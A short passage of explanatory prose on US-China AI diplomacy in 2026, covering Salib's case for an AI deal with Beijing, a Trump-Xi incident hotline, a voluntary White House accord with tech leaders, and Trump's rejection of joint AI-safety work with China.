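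Getting China's agreement looks harder than passing a law in Washington. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that Beijing will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which is roughly what the entente offered. He thought the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026 produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Around the same time, the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).
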